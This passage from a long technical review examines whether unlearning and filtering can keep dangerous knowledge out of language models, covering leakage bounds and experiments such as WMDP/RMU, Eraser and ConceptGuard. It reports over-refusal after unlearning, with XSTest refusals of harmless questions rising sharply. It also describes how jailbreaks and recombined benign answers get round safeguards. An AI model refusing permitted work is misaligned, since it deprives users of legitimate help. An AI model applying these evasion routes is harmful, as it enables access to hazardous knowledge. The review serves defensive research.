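A developer could instead choose a separate *t* for each question. With a limit of 0.05, an answer that leaks 0.04 would always pass, and one that leaks 0.1 would pass half the time. The proof for single answers would still hold, because it bounds the leakage of each question separately. Using separate values would preserve far more of the model's usefulness, but only if the developer could estimate how much every answer leaks.

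### Estimating leakage

How much an answer leaks depends on what the user already knows. In the digit example, someone who has the random digit from another source can work out the restricted digit from a single answer, which then leaks 2.30 nats instead of nothing. To guard against this person, a developer must treat that answer as if it were the restricted digit. More generally, a developer who guards against people who already have all but one of the components must treat almost every component as dangerous. If the developer leaves such people out of the calculation, the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Differential privacy avoids this choice because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker already knows.

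Measuring the change in a user's belief is difficult too. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can use a model in place of the user and compare the probabilities it assigns to the options before and after showing it the answers. Most real questions have no list of options, so the developer would have to anticipate every forbidden question and recognise every text that answered it. Any error carries over to the guarantee. If the worst answer leaks 4.0 instead of the estimated 2.0, the expected leakage over ten answers can reach 1.0, twice the budget.

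The proofs also treat the user's beliefs and the model's answers as parts of one consistent set of probabilities. In effect, the user must have accurate expectations about how the model behaves and update their beliefs accordingly. Real people may learn less because they miss an implication, or they may become confident for bad reasons.

An empty reply can also reveal information. It reveals nothing if chance alone determines when empty replies appear, but if the mechanism covers only 5% of queries, an empty reply reveals that the developer considers the question sensitive. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with private secrets rather than dangerous knowledge. Models that avoided a protected number more systematically also tended to leak more about it through harmless answers.

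Glukhov and colleagues suggest unlearning as a possible route to information censorship, if researchers can develop methods with guarantees. If a model has truly lost a fact, it can't reveal that fact to anyone, whatever they already know. But the developer would still have to estimate how much a user could learn by combining the model's remaining knowledge.

### What honest users can still learn

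The second utility theorem applies to every mechanism that keeps the expected leakage of an answer below ε, including mechanisms that nobody has invented yet. It supposes that an honest user has a question of their own, and it measures usefulness by how much an answer reduces the user's uncertainty about that question. The limit is

*honest user's gain ≤ ε + U + P*

U is how uncertain someone who knew the restricted answer would still be about the honest user's question. P is how much the model's reply raises confidence in permitted answers to the forbidden question. The limit must hold for every forbidden question and every set of starting beliefs the developer guards against, so the combination of question and beliefs with the smallest U + P determines the limit.

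Suppose an honest user is choosing among eight equally likely answers, so settling the question takes a gain of ln 8, or about 2.08. Let ε be 0.05, and suppose the reply doesn't raise confidence in any permitted answer to the forbidden question, so P is zero.

| What the restricted answer would do to the honest user's question | U | Most the honest user can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Settle it completely | 0 | 0.05 |
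| Narrow eight possibilities to four | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Reveal nothing about it | 2.08 | 2.08, the full amount |

The theorem therefore implies a serious loss only where the useful knowledge overlaps heavily with the restricted knowledge. When there is little overlap, it does not rule out a mechanism that protects the restricted answer and still gives honest users nearly everything they want. The paper's claim that effective defences "inevitably" reduce usefulness is stronger than this result supports. When overlap is small, randomised response loses far more than the theorem requires, because it withholds 39 out of 40 answers even to questions unrelated to the restricted knowledge. A developer can also forbid fewer questions, which can raise the limit but never lower it.

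P is less reassuring, because a reply can increase it either by giving good evidence for a harmless conclusion or by misleading the user into believing one. The theorem measures how much an honest user's uncertainty falls, not whether the resulting belief is true. A mechanism that gave convincing false answers might therefore satisfy the leakage limit and score well on usefulness.

The theorem also applies to only one answer at a time, so it can leave out what legitimate users lose when a developer protects a combination. In the digit example, knowing the restricted digit reveals nothing about the random digit. U is therefore as large as it can be, and under the theorem the model can give the random digit in full. The same is true of the last digit of the sum. But if the developer wants to prevent a user from combining the two, the model can't give both in full, and somebody with a legitimate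 use for one of them won't get all of it.

A limit on leakage lets the developer give part of an answer, whereas a cut removes a component entirely. The model could give the random digit in full but reveal only whether the last digit of the sum is odd or even. A user who combined these answers would narrow the restricted digit from ten possibilities to five. Their belief in the correct digit would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, a leakage of about 0.14 instead of 2.30. Honest users who only needed to know whether the digit was odd or even would lose nothing, but those who needed the exact digit would still have to find it elsewhere.

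## Experiments on whether models rebuild removed facts

Even when a removed fact follows logically from other facts, only experiments can show how often unlearning leaves those facts in a model and whether the model can combine them. Most experiments have tested only one of the two.

### Removing one fact from an invented family

Wu and colleagues ran the first experiments on deep unlearning in 2024. They trained four language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, until the models had memorised the 700 facts about the invented family. They then picked 55 family relationships and tried to remove each one separately with four unlearning methods.

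One method was gradient ascent, and another was negative preference optimisation, which is similar but limits how far the model drifts from its original state. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the target fact until the copy has overlearned it, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. The Who's Harry Potter method also trains such a copy, but uses it to adjust next-word probabilities and leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

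Wu and colleagues scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal deep unlearning set that the method removed. Since a target can have several such sets, they used the one the method came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model kept.

Suppose a model knows ten facts about the family of Camila, Xavier and Wyatt. To remove the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, the developer must also remove either her marriage to Xavier or his fatherhood of Wyatt, so a minimal set contains two facts. A method that removes only the target has 50% recall. One that removes the target, the marriage and two of the seven other facts has 100% recall, but it keeps only six of the eight facts outside the minimal set, so its accuracy is 75%.

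Gradient ascent could remove the target fact without much other damage. Removing enough facts to stop the model from deducing the target was much harder, and no method averaged at least 80% on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. The best result came from gradient ascent on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With recall of at least 80%, its accuracy averaged 77%, so forgetting one fact meant losing about 160 that the model should have kept. With accuracy of at least 80%, the best average recall was 75%.

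Even a recall of 80% is not really a success. If a method removed only eight of the ten facts in the set it came closest to removing in full, the target still follows from the remaining facts, unless the method happened to remove all of another set that the researchers' search missed.

The losses were also greatest among the facts most like the target. When gradient ascent reached 80% recall on the two larger models, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts, such as people's jobs and birthplaces, but only about 60% of the family relationships. If the same is true in science, unlearning will do the most harm to legitimate users who work in the same field as the restricted knowledge.

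### Larger models and the Harry Potter novels

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported results for two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Both models already contained many facts about Harry Potter, so the researchers did not have to train them on any. For each model, they chose as targets the 100 of these facts with the most supporting routes. They compared removing only the targets, removing the targets and every supporting fact their search had found, and removing the targets and a minimum cut. They tried each option with five unlearning algorithms.

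The forgetting score depends on the model's confidence in the supporting facts. Each route is scored on its lowest confidence, so if that falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the route scores 0.5. If the model answers wrongly or says "unknown" for any fact on the route, the route counts as broken and scores 1. The final score is an average over all routes and targets.

They measured retained knowledge by asking the models about other facts close to each target in the network and counting how many answers stayed the same. They also gave the models a general reasoning test, on which Qwen originally scored 90% and Gemma 81%. The table gives averages over the five algorithms.

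| Model | What the developer removes | Facts to forget | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 100 | 0.76 | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.92 | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.95 | 67% | 88% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 100 | 0.41 | 92% | 76% |
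| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.63 | 90% | 70% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 0.80 | 39% | 29% |

On Qwen, the cut weakened the routes almost as much as removing every supporting fact did, and it changed fewer of the nearby answers. On Gemma, the cut was less thorough, but removing every supporting fact badly damaged the model. With two of the five algorithms, Gemma repeated none of its original answers about nearby facts and scored zero on the reasoning test. It still received a perfect forgetting score, because wrong answers count as broken routes even when the model is too damaged to be useful.

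Removing only the targets greatly weakened Qwen's supporting routes. Some targets may lie on one another's routes. The unlearning may also have spread to similar facts, as it did in the invented family. If it did spread, the same imprecision that damages knowledge the developer wanted to keep also helps prevent the model from deducing the targets.

The cut also gave the algorithms 236 training examples instead of 100, an advantage unrelated to choosing the right facts. Wang and colleagues checked this on Qwen by expanding the target-only training to 236 examples. The average forgetting score rose from 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.92 for the cut, so roughly half of the cut's apparent benefit came from additional training. The expanded target-only version also left more nearby answers unchanged, at 87% against 79%.

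A score of 0.92 may not mean near-complete forgetting, because it is an average and a single surviving route can be enough to deduce the target. Qwen had about 32 routes per target in the reference network built from the novels, so a score of 0.92 could leave two or three of them fully intact.

The score also fell as the number of targets grew. With the cut on Qwen, it averaged 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest their search may have found a smaller share of the routes for the additional targets. A developer trying to remove a whole area of weapons knowledge would probably have far more than 200 targets.

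How the weights were changed also mattered. Developers often use low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. When Wang and colleagues used it on Qwen to remove only the targets, the forgetting score was negative for three of the five algorithms, meaning the model became, on balance, more confident in the supporting routes. The cut raised the average score to only 0.35.

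Wang and colleagues excluded all the supporting facts when they tested nearby answers, so the figures don't count the loss of the 136 supporting facts that the cut deliberately removed from Qwen. This is reasonable for measuring accidental damage. But when the supporting facts are indispensable components, deliberately removing them is a large part of the utility loss.

### Questions that depend on the removed fact

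The experiments with families and novels measured whether a model kept the supporting facts, but did not require it to use them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in August, tests models with questions that depend on a removed fact without mentioning it. One question asks on which continent a man named Louis Joseph held citizenship. Answering it normally requires knowing that he was a citizen of France.

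The experiments tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. The questions followed six patterns of reasoning. The citizenship question follows one of these, a chain in which one fact leads to the next. Other patterns required eliminating alternatives or reasoning backwards from a consequence that had not occurred.

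How thoroughly a fact seemed to be removed depended heavily on the question pattern. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the task-vector method reduced accuracy by 64% on chain questions but only 28% on backward questions. Gradient ascent reduced the same model's accuracy by 72% on direct questions and 33% on elimination questions. Two of the six methods made a model more accurate on some patterns than before unlearning.

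Indirect questions did not always reveal more knowledge than direct ones. For example, gradient ascent on the Llama model suppressed answers to chain questions more than answers to direct questions. The elimination results may also overstate how much knowledge the models retained. If a question names the alternatives and rules most of them out, a model might select the right one even if it has not retained the fact.

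Qian and colleagues then tried three general techniques for recovering suppressed knowledge without giving the model any new information. Indirect questions had a higher recovery rate than direct ones in 40 of the 54 combinations of model, unlearning method and recovery technique, though often by only a few percentage points. Recovery rates ranged from zero to 96%.

These results are strong evidence that unlearning often fails, but weaker evidence that models rebuild facts from harmless parts. If a model cannot name the country of someone's citizenship but can name the continent, the unlearning may only have suppressed the fact. A better erasure method could solve that problem, but it would not help if the model had lost the fact and then deduced it from others.

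### Inferring what the training data leave out

Testing whether a model can rebuild a fact requires a fact that never appears in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) examines what would happen if a developer censored a dangerous fact but left hints about it scattered across many documents. The paper uses the term "inductive out-of-context reasoning" for the ability to combine such hints. The reasoning is "out-of-context" because the hints appear only in the training data, not in the model's prompt.

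In the best-known task, the researchers gave five large cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on roughly 5,000 statements about each. The statements gave the city's distance or direction from known places at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed which city it was. When asked for each city's real name, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to pick a typical food of the hidden city from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct option an average probability of 57%.

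The other four tasks were more abstract:

- In the coin task, the model saw individual tosses and had to judge how biased the coin was. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models were not very accurate, but the probabilities they gave correctly separated the two kinds of coin in 22 of 24 training runs of GPT-3.5.
- In the function task, the model saw pairs of numbers and had to state the rule that turned one into the other. It could define most of the simple rules, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complicated ones.
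- In the mixture task, the data came from two unnamed functions, and the model had to identify both. It did better than chance but was usually wrong.
- In the parity task, the model had to work out the values of hidden variables from whether sums of them were odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. But the researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in situations relevant to safety, which would need much more complex reasoning.

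The city task was easier than a realistic case in two ways. Almost every training example was a hint, whereas hints about a censored fact would be scattered among billions of irrelevant sentences. The model had also already learned about Paris and its location, so it only had to link a new name to a familiar city. A model whose developer had removed all explicit knowledge of a weapon would have no familiar answer to link the hints to. The function task is a little closer to that situation, and the model did learn some unusual rules, such as adding 883.

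In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) got much worse results from a task that looks easier. They trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on facts about invented people. A model might learn from one example that a person was born in 2000, and from another that a second person was born the same year. When asked for the second person's birth year, their main model was right 5% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among the 20 possible years. Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text raised accuracy only to 6%.

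When the researchers put both facts in the prompt, the same model was right 100% of the time. Across the six tasks, its accuracy was between 85% and 100% with the facts in the prompt, but stayed close to chance after training on separate facts. The model could reason from the facts in the prompt, but it could not find and connect them in its weights.

Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write out the relevant facts from memory before answering. This raised its accuracy to 93.5% when it had to recall two people's birth years and say whether they matched. The training made little difference when the model had to recall who shared a birth year with whom, because it never retrieved the right person.

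The experiments do not really contradict each other. The model had thousands of hints pointing to City 50337, so it could miss many of them and still identify the city. The birth-year task involved only two facts, and the model needed both. The models also differed in size, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test any model like GPT-4.

For restricted knowledge, the results with the facts in the prompt may matter more than the failures. A user can get two permitted facts from a model and put both into a new prompt, where even a fairly small model can combine them. A model that writes out its reasoning can sometimes retrieve and combine the facts without the user's help.

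Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a different kind of inference called abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots but gave them no examples of the chatbots' replies. Pangolin always answered in German, another chatbot gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that begin with vowels.

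The researchers then showed each model replies in one chatbot's style, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name. After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. But it also did so 49% of the time with no examples, so it seems to have already preferred that name. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and there was no convincing evidence that GPT-4o mini could identify any of the three.

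A second experiment found a subtler effect: learning a description of a behaviour apparently made it easier for the model to acquire that behaviour. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on replies containing more and more words that begin with vowels. A version that had learned Axolotl's description reached 50% after four rounds of training, while a version without it needed seven.

All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger models did better in both studies that compared sizes. Models released in 2026 may not have the same limits. Two of the models' main weaknesses were in finding scattered facts and in connecting them, and greater size and written reasoning could plausibly reduce both.

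### From family trees to science

Wu and colleagues first considered using real knowledge but found the available databases too incomplete. A database might record that one country borders another without recording the reverse. As a result, they found few cases in which the recorded facts implied one another.

In a family tree, two facts are often enough to deduce a third, whereas two facts about a virus are more likely to make a third only somewhat more probable, and checking it may require an experiment. Some of the knowledge needed to connect such facts is also tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and seldom write it down. An experienced technician, for example, may know why a procedure keeps failing but be unable to explain it fully. A model cannot easily learn such knowledge from text or pass it on in an answer.

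The tests with families and novels therefore probably overstate how easily someone could rebuild a removed scientific fact with certainty. Wang and colleagues also chose the facts with the most supporting routes as targets, which adds to the overstatement because a typical fact would have fewer.

Experiments with exact rules probably underestimate how much must be removed to prevent a fact from being rebuilt. Exact rules let researchers list the derivations of a fact and calculate which components to remove to block them. When each piece of evidence only makes a conclusion more likely, there may be no small set of components whose removal is enough. For example, a developer could delete several hundred of the 5,000 statements about City 50337, and the rest would still point to the same place. Much scientific knowledge is similarly redundant because researchers confirm important results in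 several ways.

The supporting facts in these experiments are also much easier to give up than those in science would be. Hardly anyone needs a language model to know that Arthur is Ginny Weasley's father. In biology, the corresponding facts might be how a protein works or how a laboratory keeps cells alive, and every researcher who uses the model would lose them if they were removed.

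## Experiments on what unlearning costs legitimate knowledge

Researchers have also removed knowledge of biology, computer security and weapons from models, then measured what else the models lost.

These experiments usually use two collections of text, a forget set with examples of what the model should lose and a retain set with examples of what it should keep. Training changes the model's behaviour on the forget set while holding it steady on the retain set. Nothing directly protects knowledge that appears in neither set. How much legitimate knowledge the model loses therefore depends partly on what is in the retain set, and how much of that loss researchers report depends on what they test afterwards.

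### What an average score can hide

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published an unlearning method alongside their 4,157 test questions. They first called it CUT and later representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes from a text and passes to the next layer. The researchers pick one layer and a random direction, *u*, which stays the same throughout training. Training then does two things:

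1. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes the activations at that layer towards *c* × *u*, where *c* sets how large they become.
2. When the model reads text from the retain set, training penalises any difference from the activations of an untouched copy of the model.

The quantity that training minimises is

*|new activations on hazardous text − c × u|² + α × |new activations on other text − old activations on other text|²*

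where α sets how much weight to give to preservation. The later layers struggle to process the enlarged activations, so the model can no longer answer hazardous questions properly. Only three layers need to change.

The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP. The last column gives results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | General knowledge |
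|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

This was a large improvement in 2024. Three older methods lowered Zephyr's general score by 7 to 17 points and still left its biology score at about 44% or higher.

But the general score is a poor measure of the harm to the users most likely to suffer. Li and colleagues also examined Zephyr's scores in four subjects separately. Its knowledge of college biology and college computer science remained, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply. They concluded that RMU "unlearns too much", because it had removed introductory knowledge of both subjects. Such losses barely change the average, because only 166 of MMLU's 14,042 questions concern virology. A model that went from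 answering all of them correctly to answering none would lose just 1.2 points overall.

The retain set probably explains much of the damage. It consisted of Wikipedia articles on many subjects, which gave RMU little information about where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology and computer security texts for the retain set, but they wanted to avoid teaching the model the hazardous knowledge again, and RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set. If text that protects ordinary virology also tends to restore hazardous virology, the two are hard to separate with this method, though a more precise method might do it.

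The result also complicates the theory of cuts, in which a developer can remove one component and leave its neighbours alone. Li and colleagues had tried to choose a cut that would remove little legitimate knowledge. Their computer security questions concentrate on components that are mainly useful for attack, because defenders need many of the others. Unlearning still spread to ordinary computer security knowledge. The loss calculated from a list of components and tasks is therefore a minimum, and the real loss may be much greater if the unlearning method is imprecise.

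WMDP also counts some losses of legitimate knowledge as successes. Its biology questions cover research on viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. Li and colleagues included these questions because they judged that wide access to this information would benefit the public little and could be harmful. They may be right, but when a model can no longer answer a gene therapist's questions about viral vectors, the benchmark still counts that as an improvement.

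The WMDP Benchmark includes chemistry questions but does not report unlearning chemistry. The researchers were less certain in this field that the reduction in risk would outweigh the harm to the model's general capabilities. This was a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that even researchers who favoured unlearning expected the harm to differ between fields.

Legitimate users may also lose useful knowledge while the hazardous knowledge remains in the model. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes so few layers. *ConceptGuard* cites later research in which further training or changes to the model's activations largely reversed RMU's effect.

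### Two early findings that seem to disagree

Unlearning can also damage ordinary knowledge. In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget instructions for making a weapon. They then asked it about the uses of a common chemical connected with those instructions. The original model listed nine applications, but the altered model mentioned only "several medical and industrial applications" and advised the user to follow professional instructions.

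Average scores again showed little of the damage. Training with gradient ascent alone lowered the model's average across seven general tests from 63.6% to 62.2%.

The altered model was trained without a retain set. Lu and colleagues used this example to explain why their full method, Eraser, adds protection for the specific things a harmful text mentions. A language model lists these things, and a template turns each one into an ordinary question, such as what it can do or where to find it. The original model answers the questions, and training keeps the altered model's answers close to the original ones. Another training objective preserves the original model's refusals. With both additions, the average score recovered to 63.8%, and the success rate of one well-known jailbreak fell from 19.6% to 0.6%.

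As a control, Lu and colleagues also had the model unlearn random strings of text that contained no knowledge. The same jailbreak's success rate fell to 5.4%, and the general average fell by 1.9 points. When they restored general performance with the two additional objectives, the jailbreak's success rate returned to 19.0%. An unlearned model may therefore seem safer partly because it is worse at following instructions in general.

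Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, found much less damage. They trained models to unlearn answers to 100 harmful requests, and the models also became less likely to answer 100 others. They called this the ripple effect. The success rate of hand-written jailbreaks on the new requests fell from 67.8% to 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 74.2% to 1.7% for Mistral 7B.

If forgetting spreads from one harmful answer to another, it might also spread to harmless knowledge. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 benign questions, each related to something the models had unlearned. Llama gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%.

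The training probably explains part of the difference from the chemical example. Zhang and colleagues included 1,000 ordinary conversations as a retain set and taught the models to refuse harmful requests. The Llama 2 model that forgot the chemical's uses was trained without either. Eraser's additions to gradient ascent restored most of what gradient ascent alone had damaged, at least on general tests.

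The choice of questions matters too. A single example chosen to illustrate a problem shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. GPT-4o's questions are a larger sample, but some require only general knowledge, such as how a city's water supply works. Such knowledge appears in so many places in the training data that it may survive considerable damage to the model.

The same Llama model did much worse on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions whose wording resembles that of dangerous ones. Llama refused 4.0% of them before unlearning and 29.6% afterwards, while Mistral's refusals rose from 2.8% to 7.2%. Llama lost almost nothing on the first test but about a quarter of its answers on XSTest, so the estimated harm from unlearning depends heavily on which test is used.

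Differences in scoring may account for the rest. Lu and colleagues compared the altered model's answer with the original's, which made the loss of nine specific uses obvious. Zhang and colleagues judged whether each answer was detailed and useful, but they give no scoring rule and no results for the models before unlearning. An answer that listed five uses instead of nine would probably have passed. Eraser's broader test counted refusals on 150 harmless questions about harmful topics, and refusals rose by only 0.66 percentage points. This test could miss an answer like the vague one about the chemical, which was not a refusal.

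The two findings are therefore compatible, since crude unlearning can remove ordinary knowledge but fairly simple precautions can preserve most of it. We can learn little from either finding about specialist questions, where Li and colleagues found the greatest losses.

Zhang and colleagues also found that unlearning worked poorly on some requests. An automated jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites its prompt still succeeded on 15% of the new requests for Llama and 26% for Mistral. Many of the failures involved open-ended requests, such as those for a persuasive article that denies a historical atrocity. Instructions for a particular harmful act tend to share many steps, so unlearning one version weakens others. But two misleading articles on the same subject may use such different arguments that they have almost nothing in common.

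The theory of cuts would predict this. Knowledge that everyone must obtain in much the same way has few derivations, with shared components that a developer can try to remove. A misleading article has so many derivations that breaking them all would mean removing knowledge of history and rhetoric and the ability to write. Zhang and colleagues also had trouble with requests whose harmfulness depends on context, such as how to build a chemical sprayer, which a farmer might need.

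The models can still answer benign questions about nearly everything related to the harmful answers, so many of the components probably remain. The changes in word probabilities fit this interpretation. After unlearning, Llama became very unlikely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a phrase such as "Here are some ways". When the request was about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of beginning with "Here" fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. Part of what Llama learned was when to help, although it also became less likely to produce specific harmful details.

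### Removing a harmful use and keeping the concept

A developer who wants both safety and useful answers might therefore try to remove only the harmful use of a concept. ConceptGuard, released in August 2026, tests this approach with 2,583 pairs of examples across 68 concepts. Each pair starts with a harmful request and answer from an existing collection. GPT-5 identified the concept involved, then wrote a benign question about the same concept and an answer of similar length. One pair contrasts a request for a program that steals user data with a question about how to protect user data.

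The researchers first trained each model on both the harmful and the benign answers in every pair. They then applied an unlearning method, using the harmful answers as the forget set and the benign answers as the retain set. Finally, they asked the model harmful and benign questions, and GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness or helpfulness. Contextual separation is the average helpfulness of replies to benign questions minus the average harmfulness of replies to harmful ones. A model that fully answers every question scores about zero, as does one that gives useless replies to everything.

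The experiments covered four unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Besides gradient ascent and RMU, the methods were SimNPO, which penalises the model for giving high probability to harmful answers, and UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own word probabilities, adjusted to give less weight to the harmful text. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
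|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign answers and refusals instead | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on benign answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model about as harmless as it was originally, but removed all the helpfulness it had gained and left it slightly less helpful than the original. RMU preserved more of the helpfulness but also more of the harm. The model in the last row never saw the harmful answers, so it shows what successful unlearning should achieve. Its separation is twice RMU's, which shows that the model can be helpful on one half of the pairs and harmless on the other. The difficulty is undoing the harmful training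 afterwards. Leaving out harmful examples at this stage is a small-scale form of data filtering.

RMU worked better on larger models. Its separation rose from 0.26 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen to 0.53 on the 32-billion-parameter one. Part of this gain was already present in the original models, whose separation rose from 0.22 to 0.38. But RMU's advantage over the original also grew, from 0.04 to 0.15, which suggests that the two uses may be easier to separate in larger models.

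Developers may find it hard to predict which legitimate users will lose most. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst-separated for all four on Llama.

The benchmark probably makes separation look easier than it is. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, so a model might distinguish them partly by style. The test questions are also based on the training answers, so memorising those answers helps a model score well. ConceptGuard excludes concepts such as bioterrorism, where even asking for information may be dangerous, so its results apply more to fraud and disinformation than to catastrophic weapons.

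*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, tries to protect benign uses mathematically. It belongs to a family of methods that restrict how unlearning can change a model, including Sondej and Yang's collapse of irrelevant representations (2025). Its distinguishing feature is that it uses benign questions from the same fields as the hazardous ones to decide what to protect. The main version works as follows:

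1. Run 2,076 of ConceptGuard's benign questions through the model and record the activations that enter certain layers.
2. Find the main directions in which these activations point, enough to account for 95% of their total squared size.
3. Train the model to make hazardous text less probable, but remove the protected directions from each activation before the new weights act on it.

Suppose an activation consisted of only two numbers and benign questions used only the first, so the first is the protected direction. Removing that direction from a benign activation such as (3, 0) leaves (0, 0), so the new weights have no effect. Removing it from a hazardous activation such as (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), and unlearning can act on the 4.

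Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and in the layers that the method changed, the protected directions took up 8% of them on average, leaving most of them available for unlearning. But the guarantee covers only activations that lie entirely within the protected directions, and those directions come from a limited sample of questions. In a separate measurement in the models' middle and later layers, increasing the sample from 10 to 500 benign questions raised the protected share from 4.0% to 26.6%. Covering every legitimate question scientists might ask could require a considerably larger share.

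The paper reports results for four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. "Hazardous requests answered" is the share of ConceptGuard's harmful test requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
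| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Qwen became much more likely to refuse harmful requests but still answered nearly as many of WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions correctly as before. Granite lost hazardous knowledge, but its general-knowledge score fell by about twice as many percentage points. SmolLM, which almost never refused before, hardly changed. The paper acknowledges that the method mostly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the underlying facts.

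The evidence that the method protects benign knowledge is weaker than the mathematics might suggest. All four models answered more than 99% of the benign questions both before and after training, but the test counted any reply other than a refusal as an answer, even if it was wrong. A version of Qwen trained without the protected directions also showed no loss on this measure. The paper compares the method with this version and with the unmodified models, but not with RMU, so it is unclear whether the protection reduces the damage that Li and colleagues found.

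### When every request is benign

Both projects concern requests that reveal a harmful purpose. Better separation would help legitimate users there, because a model could refuse to write a program that steals data but still explain how to protect it. The claim about harmless parts instead concerns a user who asks only benign questions and combines the answers.

ConceptGuard scores each question separately, so a model could achieve perfect separation and still supply every component.

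Orthogonal boundary unlearning protects the components even more directly. The activations of a benign request for a component should lie mostly within the protected directions, and the method is designed to leave the answer unchanged. In the example with two numbers, such a request might produce the activation (3, 0), like any other benign request. A developer could let unlearning affect the component by leaving these requests out of the protected sample, but then legitimate users would lose the answers too. Eraser involves the same choice, because it is designed to preserve the model's knowledge of the things that harmful instructions mention.

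More precise unlearning can still help when each derivation includes a component with few legitimate uses. Li and colleagues looked for components that mainly serve attackers, but removing these also damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. A method that removed them cleanly would bring the loss of legitimate knowledge closer to the theoretical minimum. But it could not reduce that minimum, so it would help little when some derivation consists entirely of indispensable components.

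Separation can also make recombination harder for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. A user who has collected several harmless answers may need the model to explain how they fit together, and that request might reveal the purpose. A model that distinguishes harmful uses well could then refuse. This would protect less against experts, who can combine the answers unaided, or against anyone who can give the answers to another model. It also fails if the user can split the combining step into questions that each look benign.

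To measure how much protection unlearning provides, researchers could ask an unlearned model only benign questions, have a person or another model combine the replies, and test how much the combined replies help in reaching a restricted answer. If they help as much as the original model's replies, unlearning has preserved legitimate knowledge without preventing recombination. If they help much less, researchers would need to check whether the model has lost a component that few people need or has become worse at answering benign questions.

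## Experiments on keeping dangerous knowledge out during training

If developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, they don't have to remove it from the model later. Filtering should avoid the damage that unlearning does to related knowledge, and it leaves nothing in the weights for an attacker to restore. But someone still has to decide which texts are hazardous, and legitimate users lose whatever the filter removes by mistake.

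### Filtering biology out of the training text

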